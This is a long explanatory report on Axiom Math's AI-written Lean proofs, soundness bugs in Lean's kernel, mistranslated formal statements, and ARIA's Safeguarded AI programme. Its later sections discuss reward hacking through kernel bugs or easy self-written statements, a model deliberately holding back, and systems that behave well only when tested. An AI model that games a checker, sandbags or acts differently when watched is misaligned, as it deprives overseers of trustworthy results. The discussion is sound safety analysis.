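# Axiom Math's machine-checked proofs and what they imply for AI safety and oversight

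## What Axiom Math builds and how Lean checks a proof

Axiom Math is a startup in Palo Alto, California, whose AI writes mathematical proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program checks every step, so the AI's mistakes are tolerable because a proof with a false step should not pass. This approach is appealing for AI safety because nobody yet knows how to make a powerful AI system completely reliable, and a reliable check on its output might be a workable substitute. The approach has gone furthest in mathematics, which makes mathematics a good place to study what such a check can and cannot do.

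Carina Hong, the founder and chief executive, left a joint law and mathematics programme at Stanford to start Axiom Math. The company began operating in July 2025, according to *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026), an announcement by Menlo Ventures, the largest backer in its latest funding round. It launched publicly that October, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the founders hoped to build a model that could create "entirely new knowledge". SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) reports a $64 million seed round and a $200 million Series A in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Shubho Sengupta, the chief technology officer, came from Meta's AI research lab. Ken Ono, a well-known number theorist, left a tenured professorship at the University of Virginia to become the company's founding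 mathematician.

Hong described the intended product to Thought Economics as an AI mathematician with a prover that finds proofs, a conjecturer that proposes new statements for the prover to attempt, and a knowledge base that records what mathematicians already know. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into Lean, connects these parts, and Hong considers it at least as important as proving.

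### A theorem one line long

Take the fact that if a = b, then b = a. In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
theorem swap_eq (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a :=
  Eq.symm h
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the formal statement, the claim to be proved. It introduces two natural numbers, a and b, assumes that a = b, names that assumption h, and puts the conclusion, b = a, after the last colon. The proof, on the second line, applies `Eq.symm` to h. `Eq.symm` is a result from Lean's library that turns a proof of "x equals y" into a proof of "y equals x".

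Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type, so it can check a proof mechanically by checking types. The kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each finished proof, determines that `Eq.symm h` proves b = a, checks that this matches the conclusion in the statement, and accepts the proof. The library result rests on two basic rules of equality, that everything equals itself and that equals may replace equals. Using h to replace the first a in a = a with b gives b = a. If the second line contained only `h`, a human reader would accept it, but Lean would report an error because h proves a = b and the statement requires b = a.

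Real proofs run to hundreds or thousands of lines, and their authors mostly write short commands called tactics, which Lean expands into the fully explicit form that the kernel checks. The kernel doesn't use any information about who wrote the proof or how, so a finished Lean proof is a certificate that anyone can recheck without trusting its author, whether a person or a machine. In *Can We Trust AI?*, an October 2025 conversation hosted by Madrona, another of Axiom's investors, Hong said that Lean returns either a check mark or an error message, which the model uses to revise the proof and try again.

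A theorem's statement tends to be far shorter than its proof. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, prints the formal statement of that theorem in four lines. The theorem is that for any exponent n of at least 3 and any positive whole numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The proof that a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents produced in September 2026 has some 13 million lines, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. No human will read those, but a sceptic who wants to know what the agents proved can start with the four-line statement.

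### From a question in English to a checked proof

Axiom's system is called AxiomProver. *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Axiom's own staff, gives the clearest account of a single run, and its theorem is simple enough to follow.

It concerns the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions B₂, B₄, B₆ and so on that appear throughout number theory. A prime p is regular if it divides none of their numerators up to index p − 3. Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's Last Theorem for regular prime exponents in the nineteenth century, but infinitely many primes are irregular. The paper uses a weaker condition, calling p partially regular if it divides none of the numerators up to index √p/(log p)^α, for a fixed α greater than 1/2. For example, 691 is irregular because it divides the numerator of B₁₂, but it is partially regular because the shorter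 range ends at index 10 or earlier.

The theorem is that almost all primes are partially regular. More exactly, the number of exceptions up to X is at most a constant times X/(log X)^(2α). There are about X/log X primes up to X, and 2α is greater than 1, so the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as X grows. The proof works by counting prime factors. Any prime that fails the test for the first m Bernoulli numbers with even index must divide the product of their numerators. The logarithm of this product is at most a constant times m² log m, so the product has at most a constant times m² different prime factors. Setting m to √X/(log X)^α gives the bound.

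AxiomProver received problem.tex, which gave the statement in ordinary mathematical English, and a second file that specified the version of Lean to use. It returned problem.lean, which contained the formal statement, and solution.lean, which contained the complete proof. Chen and colleagues report that nobody gave it hints or other help. In a separate experiment with extra resources, AxiomProver also found that the constant in the bound can be 10 whatever the value of α, and they added this result to the paper.

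The theorem was new as far as its authors knew, but they call the methods standard for specialists, so the run shows an AI doing competent research unaided, at a level well below a famous open problem. AxiomProver wrote both the formal statement and the proof. If it had mistranslated problem.tex, the kernel could still have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so someone has to read problem.lean to check that it states the intended theorem.

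Software has to compare the two Lean files and confirm that solution.lean proves exactly the statement in problem.lean, with no unfinished steps and no extra assumptions. Compiling solution.lean is not enough, because Lean accepts a correct proof of any statement, including one slightly easier than the statement in problem.lean. Lean also gives only a warning when an author leaves part of a proof unfinished with the placeholder `sorry`. Axiom checks proofs with AXLE, the Axiom Lean Engine, which *Releasing AXLE* (Schneidman, Xin and Cummins, 2026) announced as a free public service. Its tools include one that verifies proofs and one that extracts theorems from a file. *Releasing AXLE* reports that the engine had already handled millions of requests inside the company, for uses ranging from training models to work on open conjectures, including the partial regularity result.

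Outside tools serve the same purpose. Axiom reports that it verified its competition solutions with one called SafeVerify, according to *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's forum. Such precautions matter more when the author is an AI. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises running further tests on AI-written code before drawing conclusions from the fact that Lean accepts it, and mentions a past bug in Lean itself.

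After AxiomProver finishes, people write the paper. Chen and colleagues had to work through the code, reconstruct its ideas and build a new narrative, which they did without AI. The file solution.lean has about 3,500 lines, and more than 1,000 of them establish a consequence of a classical theorem that the human version cites in a sentence. The published argument does not look much like the Lean proof, and the machine check covers only the Lean proof. It does not cover the paper's consequences for class groups, the algebraic objects that first made regular primes interesting, because these depend on deep older theorems that the paper cites and AxiomProver did not prove again.

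### Competitions, conjectures and whole textbooks

Axiom first became widely known for its results on the Putnam, an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates in which the median score is often zero or one out of 120. AxiomProver solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 contest. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the repository that holds the solutions, reports that the system had solved eight when the contest ended and solved the other four over the following days. The company's investors call this a perfect score and compare it with the five that humans have achieved in almost a century, but eight full solutions are worth 80 points, and the best human that year scored 110. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, the notes to a podcast interview with Hong, rightly notes that nobody knows what the other contestants would have scored with more time. The result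 was still striking for a company five months old. The first problem took 110 minutes and produced a proof of 652 lines.

By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers built on AxiomProver's proofs, according to the company. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported this claim but did not name the journals. In the article, Ono said the system had in some cases taken an open problem and returned a complete, machine-checked proof after working on its own for roughly 24 hours.

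Axiom Math's autumn results are much more significant than its earlier ones. Its *Selected publications* lists an October proof about Dedekind zeta functions, which generalise the Riemann zeta function to other number systems. The proof shows that none of these functions has a zero in a band of width 1/32 at the edge of the region where zeros could lie. The next day, the mathematician Manjul Bhargava used the result in work on a famous conjecture of Emil Artin. The newest entry, from December, concerns the full Riemann hypothesis for one large class of these number systems.

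The entries on that list differ in how much of the work the AI did and in what the proofs assume. AxiomProver autonomously developed an improved bound for the Collatz problem when asked to formalize and improve another mathematician's work, whereas a theorem on polynomials in three variables took weeks of collaboration between people and the AI. Several entries describe a result as verified "assuming existing literature", which means that Lean has checked that the new theorem follows from certain published theorems, but has not checked those theorems themselves. Mathematicians normally rely on published results in this way, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof in which Lean has checked those results too.

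Axiom has also begun to remove that weakness by formalizing the literature. In October it released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, often described as the longest proof in mathematics. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* followed in early November, with some 16 million lines covering a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. Autoformalization on this scale was unreliable until recently. Quanta Magazine notes that a May 2026 Meta paper that claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks turned out to be full of errors. Quanta also found independent experts satisfied with Axiom's work, including Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, a central effort to formalize mathematics in Lean.

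### What Axiom means by "verified AI"

Axiom calls its approach "verified AI". In her statement on the Series A round, which Chowdhry reproduced in *Axiom*, Hong describes verified AI as more than a safeguard for critical systems and says that it is about superintelligence. "My main motivation has never been about hallucination", she told one of her investors in Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*. She expected the industry to bring hallucination under control anyway.

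Hong expects the benefits of proofs to compound. Her example, in the Latent Space interview, is Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician whom G. H. Hardy persuaded to write out proofs. The proofs let others build on Ramanujan's intuitions, and writing them reportedly sharpened those intuitions too. For a model, the compounding happens through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones. That signal is hard to get for mathematical arguments in ordinary language, and Hong said in Madrona's October 2025 conversation that developers have had to rely on the votes of thousands of language-model agents. Lean gives a yes or no with little computation, and every proof that passes can then serve as training data or as a building block for later proofs. Because Lean checks only correctness, a model could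 still fill a library with true statements that nobody needs.

This is an argument about capability. The check that lets a person trust the output also lets the model improve faster. In the Series A statement, Hong welcomes the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

Hong also argues that generative AI rests on probabilistic models "which we don't understand" and that with such a system "it makes sense for you to have some deterministic component". She presented this to Madrona as a point about symmetry, an argument more likely to persuade a mathematician than an engineer. She made a better case in October 2025. If billions of AI agents work on complex systems and hand results to each other, people cannot check a thousand-line proof by hand every time, and an error that one agent passes on becomes the next agent's starting point. This is close to the concerns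 of AI oversight, although she was describing a product.

Axiom's investors go a good deal further. "It cannot hallucinate, and it can prove its outputs are safe", Menlo Ventures wrote of Axiom's technology, adding that Axiom removes both the risk of wrong outputs and the risk of unforeseen openings for attackers. Madrona's *Axiom Math and the Founders Who Work at the Frontier* speaks more carefully of knowing when AI-written code is provably correct, with enough rigour to stake a critical system on it. Menlo's version does not follow from how Lean works. The model can produce as much nonsense as any other; the kernel refuses to certify it. And a proof about a program shows that the program has the properties someone wrote down, which makes it safe only if those properties add up to safety. Hong herself concedes the difficulty. "Humans are bad at specifying everything we want", she told Latent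 Space, having just said that anything people can specify can be proved. (Taken literally that is too strong, since Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements beyond proof or refutation.)

Axiom's published work does not address AI safety and alignment in the usual sense of keeping capable AI systems from acting against human interests. The AXLE announcement promises "safe proof verification", but "safe" here refers to the soundness of the check. The partial regularity paper and the list of selected publications are about mathematics. Hong may have come closer to the subject in a March 2026 interview. TBPN Digest's *Axiom Math raises $200M to build mathematical superintelligence using formal verification* (2026) summarises the company's bet as one that does not depend on solving interpretability, the problem of understanding what goes on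 inside a model. This is a third party's summary, so it is weak evidence that Hong or Axiom has a safety strategy. The idea that Axiom's way of working could be a model for trustworthy AI in general has to be judged separately from what the company has said.

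## What a checked proof establishes and what it leaves to trust

Anyone who relies on an AI's theorem because Lean accepted the proof is depending on three premises:

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The formal statement means what people take it to mean.
3. The theorem that passed the check is the one that someone is reporting, with no unfinished steps or extra assumptions.

If all three premises hold, people can rely on the theorem whether the AI that proved it is careful, careless or hostile, which is why checked proofs are attractive for oversight. The premises still depend on the kernel, the computer that runs it, the definitions in the statement and the people who read them. These make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a passed check to mean what it seems to.

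Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This strict classification makes sense for oversight, even if a model is only trying to prove a theorem, because a check that works only on honest authors would be of little use.

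### Whether the checker accepts only valid proofs

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance and without any `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. But the disproof was invalid, and it passed only because of a soundness bug, a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false.

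Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and reported the bug. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the faulty kernel could have accepted a "proof" of any statement. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix within an hour. They released a corrected version the same day and advised anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well (Lean, 2026).

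De Moura describes the bug as a mistake in the program, not in the logic. The logic has some support from outside Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result that translates between set theory and a logic of the same family as Lean's, given some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. That leaves programming errors as the main worry, and AI has turned out to be very good at finding them. Days before the Collatz episode, Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). After the episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the kernel. Lean (2026) lists a dozen kernel repairs for the August release. Two of them fixed flaws that affected even comparator, the tool the manual recommends for suspect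 proofs, unless the user also ran a second checker.

De Moura's main defence is to have several kernels, written separately, check the same proof. If independent kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have stayed hidden (Lean, June 2026 presentation). Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was unconvinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and nanoda had just failed too. Paulson would rather make kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of data, whereas systems such as HOL Light construct these from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction.

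Paulson's objection became weaker within two days. De Moura explains in his postmortem that the disproof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof, and it caught all the mistakes Selsam found. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its author had ported that part of the code, so adding kernels helps only if people write them independently. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

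By October Lean came with four additional kernels, and a single command runs them all. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, which is somewhat circular, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if Claude's proof depended on it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a second language, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm.

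Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the mathematicians who rushed to check it used the proof checker con-leche. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. But De Moura warns that the current way of running outside kernels won't scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that people now propose.

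Unlike an AI's assurance that it was careful, a Lean proof can also be rechecked after someone finds a bug in the kernel that verified it. Once the developers have fixed the bug, anyone can run old proofs through the kernel again and find out which ones fail.

### Whether the statement means what people think

Xena gives an example of a formal statement that looks right but isn't. Two lines of Lean define Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The real theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Lean still compiles it because it is properly formed.

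This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the result with a sound checker. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) made one on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a condition on the sum of the primes minus the even number. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore count as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 up. The proof is easy and valid, and all six kernels in the test accepted it. Among the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tried, the pair was a real solution only for 6.

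Checking the proof with more kernels does not catch this kind of error. Someone has to read the statement and every definition it uses, and the amount of reading varies enormously. Fermat's Last Theorem requires little. Anthropic reports that comparator matched the statement its agents proved to the one already in Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked. No one then has to read the 13 million lines of proof. For the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, Xena found a proposed formal statement that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

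Axiom's classification of finite simple groups falls between these two. A group is a system of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of certain infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages. The machine check is therefore probably stricter than human refereeing was on the correctness of individual steps.

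The theorem's statement is less secure. According to Xena, its meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. These definitions are in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

Earlier formalizations rarely had this problem, because people wrote the definitions themselves. Floris van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) gives a hand-written Lean statement of this same theorem and deliberately omits the proofs. Johan Commelin wanted to update that work, and argued in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that people should keep writing the statement themselves even if AI took over the proofs.

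Xena replies that the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's agents could not have proved it. This is a good argument against errors that leave a group out, but not against definitions that let too much in. If one of the infinite families were defined so loosely that it included groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be weaker and the proof could still go through, as in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach. A gross error of this kind is unlikely, since a trivial statement shouldn't need a proof of 43 million lines, but a subtle error could survive.

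### Whether the checked theorem is the one reported

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. About 290 of them came with Lean code that Xena could compare with the text. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who takes "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean checked this result" would be wrong about one time in eight.

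Even when the theorems match, the written proof may differ from the checked one. OpenAI announced in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and it supplied a written proof and a Lean formalization. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task no algorithm can perform. This rules out a program that translates every text correctly, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from reading one statement and deciding whether it is the right one.

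Despite this criticism, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little remaining doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct. They find the written proof mostly incomprehensible and base their confidence on the Lean version instead.

Hidden assumptions are easier to deal with, because software can look for them. Comparator takes a challenge file, containing the statement with gaps where the proof should go, and a solution file that fills the gaps. In an example from *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), the challenge is to give a number and prove that it is greater than 37, and the solution gives 38 with a proof. Comparator would reject a solution that changed the 37 to 36. The person running comparator also lists the axioms the proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones, and Lean's instructions explain how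 to add nanoda as a second kernel. If an AI also writes the challenge, as AxiomProver did with the theorem on partially regular primes, comparator only shows that two of the AI's files agree.

The remaining step is to run the check, which takes substantial computing resources for the largest proofs. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, to look at its proof. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

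Xena turns this into four questions to ask of Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an attempt to answer them for 26 files on a website written by instances of an AI model. All six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved. The self-audit is small, but its results fit the OpenAI case, in that the kernels agreed and most of the errors were in the English descriptions.

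### What the proof does not reveal about the AI

If a proof passes all of these tests, the theorem is as reliable as anything in mathematics, but the result shows little about the system that produced the proof. The same proof gets the same result whether a model produced it to help its operators or to win their trust for some later purpose. A long record of valid proofs is therefore evidence of mathematical skill, but poor evidence of what the model will do with a bank account, where no kernel checks its actions.

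The certificate also covers only what someone submits to the checker. It does not cover a model's summary of what it proved, its advice on what to try next or its assessment of whether a result matters. If a model reports that it could not find a proof, the kernel has nothing to check, and a model that was holding back would look the same as one that had tried its best.

The proof doesn't record what the AI did while it was working, either. Avigad and colleagues report that mathematicians were angry with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes result, partly because of concerns about how the company had obtained it and who deserved credit for the ideas. A Lean file couldn't settle either question. Checking a proof can also be risky. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all the files on a computer.

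People can therefore rely on a checked theorem without trusting the AI that proved it, as long as they take only the theorem from it. The proof offers almost no evidence about whether it is safe to give the same AI access to the internet or control of a laboratory.

### Proof checkers as a training reward

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning with the checker's verdict as the reward. Such training risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model that has to pass twenty tests might write a program that stores the twenty expected answers. David Dalrymple, who directs an AI safety programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to hack, because the model must prove its code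 correct for all cases, not just the tested ones. The program with the stored answers would fail because no such proof exists for it.

Two shortcuts remain, and one is a bug in the kernel. "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut", de Moura warned in May, calling the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety, and the bugs of the following summer showed that capable models can find such shortcuts. In the cases described above, though, a person was working with the AI. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. Training could be different, because it involves a huge number of attempts and reinforces whatever earns the reward. A model could stumble on a bug without intending to cheat, and since a proof of `False` can be used to prove any statement, the bug would earn the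 reward on every problem. Developers would probably notice if a model suddenly solved every problem, but it would be harder to catch one that used the bug only on the hardest problems. That is a good reason to recheck rewarded proofs with kernels not used in training.

The other shortcut is to change the statement being proved. Bastounis and colleagues warn that if an AI's translation counts as a success once Lean accepts it, the AI could easily alter the meaning to get it accepted. A model that writes its own formal statements has an incentive to write easy ones, and improving the kernel doesn't remove that incentive. Training on statements that people or a separate system have fixed in advance avoids the problem, but somebody has to get those statements right.

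Even if no model could hack the reward, training a model to satisfy the kernel would make it better at formal proof, but nothing in the reward would favour honesty about anything else. Anthropic finds that writing Lean also seems to help Claude prove new results, because it can test its ideas on partial proofs as it goes. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models on tools like ARIA's and welcomes this, arguing that models better at formal proof will make the tools more valuable.

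Someone worried about the pace of AI progress may be less pleased, because the company gets a more capable model even if safety doesn't improve. Safety improves only if somebody writes down the properties that matter and refuses to use any output that lacks a proof of them.

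## Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Mathematicians can reject any theorem that lacks a proof because a theorem is already a precise claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar rule for AI systems that act in the world, where someone first has to make the claim to be proved precise. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

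They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance about a dangerous system. Testers learn much less from finding no failures than from finding one, because users will try things the testers did not. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

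### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, comes with a numerical safety guarantee that rests on three parts.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For each situation and action, it gives the possible results and their probabilities. Where the probabilities are unknown, it can give a set of possible ones, and the guarantee must then hold for all of them. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. Formally, for each combination of a world model and a policy (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions), it assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone is harmed. The verifier calculates or bounds that number. A typical guarantee is that, under the model, the probability of harm stays below a stated limit, which should ideally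 come from public deliberation.

Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. It could show that a medical AI never recommends more than a certain dose of a drug. Whether that dose is safe depends on the human body, so a proof of safety would need a model of the body.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

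- **World models** run from level 0 to level 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Level 5 dispenses with the model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world.
- **Specifications** run from level 0 to level 7. At level 2 an opaque AI interprets instructions in ordinary language, at level 3 people write formal rules for a few manageable properties, and level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context.
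- **Verifiers** run from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Level 9 gives a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8.

A high grade for one part does not make up for a low grade for another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 model bounds the probability of harm only inside a simulator that nobody understands.

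Lean mathematics has a counterpart for every part except the world model:

| | AI controller for a power grid | Mathematics in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted AI | The AI that designs the controller and looks for a proof | The prover |
| World model | Equations for generators, demand and faults | None |
| Specification | Limits on blackouts and other harm | The formal statement |
| Verifier | A program that checks certificates | The kernel |
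| What a pass establishes | Harm is unlikely enough if the model is right | The statement follows from the axioms |

Pure mathematics comes closest to level 5, since a theorem about prime numbers is true in every possible world and describes nothing specific to ours. A Lean proof of 13 million lines is at level 9 for verification, because no person could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider that level sufficient for formal proofs because, they argue, people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. Lean's official kernel is more complicated than that, as Paulson complained.

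### A gatekeeper for the power grid

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a version of this. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), centres on a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI's output take effect only if it comes with a valid certificate. One suggested use was balancing an electricity grid, which means matching supply to demand from moment to moment. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022/3.

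Engineers would first write a model of the grid with AI assistance, and human experts would audit every change to it. The people affected would agree on what the controller must achieve and how much risk they would accept. An AI would then train a neural network to run the grid and search for a proof that the network met these requirements. The network would control the grid only if a checker accepted the proof.

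A sample specification in the thesis requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This comparison keeps storm damage from counting against the controller. On a power grid, however, doing nothing could cause a blackout, so a very bad controller might look harmless by comparison. A proof checker would not detect this problem, because the specification is well formed. Engineers would do better to compare the controller with the grid's existing control system.

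An invented and greatly simplified example shows what a certificate might contain. Britain's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz, but the frequency drifts when supply and demand diverge. Suppose engineers want to keep it within 0.25 hertz of 50. In their model, the controller reduces any deviation to at most 80% of its size each second, while disturbances add at most 0.05 hertz. If the deviation is at most 0.25 hertz now, then a second later it is at most 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25 hertz. The same argument applies to every later second, so the frequency never leaves the permitted range. Finding such a controller may be very hard, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

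If two power stations fail at once and the disturbance is 0.1 hertz, the deviation can reach 0.3. The proof is still valid, but the model it relies on is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues would include the chance of such an error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose each step lasts one second and ε is one in 100 million. The risk is then about one in 28,000 over an hour, which meets the thesis's sample limit of one in 10,000, but about one in 1,200 over a day, which exceeds it.

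The checker can confirm this calculation but not the value of ε. Engineers have to estimate ε from records of past faults, which won't include a kind of cyberattack that nobody has tried yet.

Because such guarantees weaken with time, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, then verifying it again. They also want software to monitor whether events still fit the model. Operators can't simply switch off a grid controller when events no longer fit, so the design needs a backup. In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple describes a backup policy that performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. The revision also allows some estimates that are certain to become correct only with unlimited computation. This assurance, level 7 for verifiers, is considerably weaker than a Lean proof.

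### How the programme changed

ARIA committed £59 million over four years. Dalrymple hoped the money would change how power grids are managed and also convince the world's leading AI developers and governments that they could use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. In his model of their incentives, they could rationally agree to this if making the world safe from rogue AI took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. He estimated that the plan was then perceived as taking 30 years and delivering 3%, so a successful demonstration had to make it look both faster and more valuable.

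The programme had strands for tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning strand was to give £18 million to a single non-profit, which would adapt frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check. ARIA cancelled this strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. He now expected many of the necessary skills to arrive "by default".

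He was right about finding proofs. Less than a year later, AI agents had formalized the classification of finite simple groups. AI has not yet had comparable success in modelling power grids or supply chains. The award would also have paid for things AI progress does not provide. According to the revised thesis, ARIA wanted the recipient to have world-class cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to ensure that the benefits of AI substantially exceeded the risks.

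ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the round was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than general chatbot access. That made sense if companies might withhold their most dangerous models from the public, but ARIA concluded that they would not. ARIA let first-round projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains that had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

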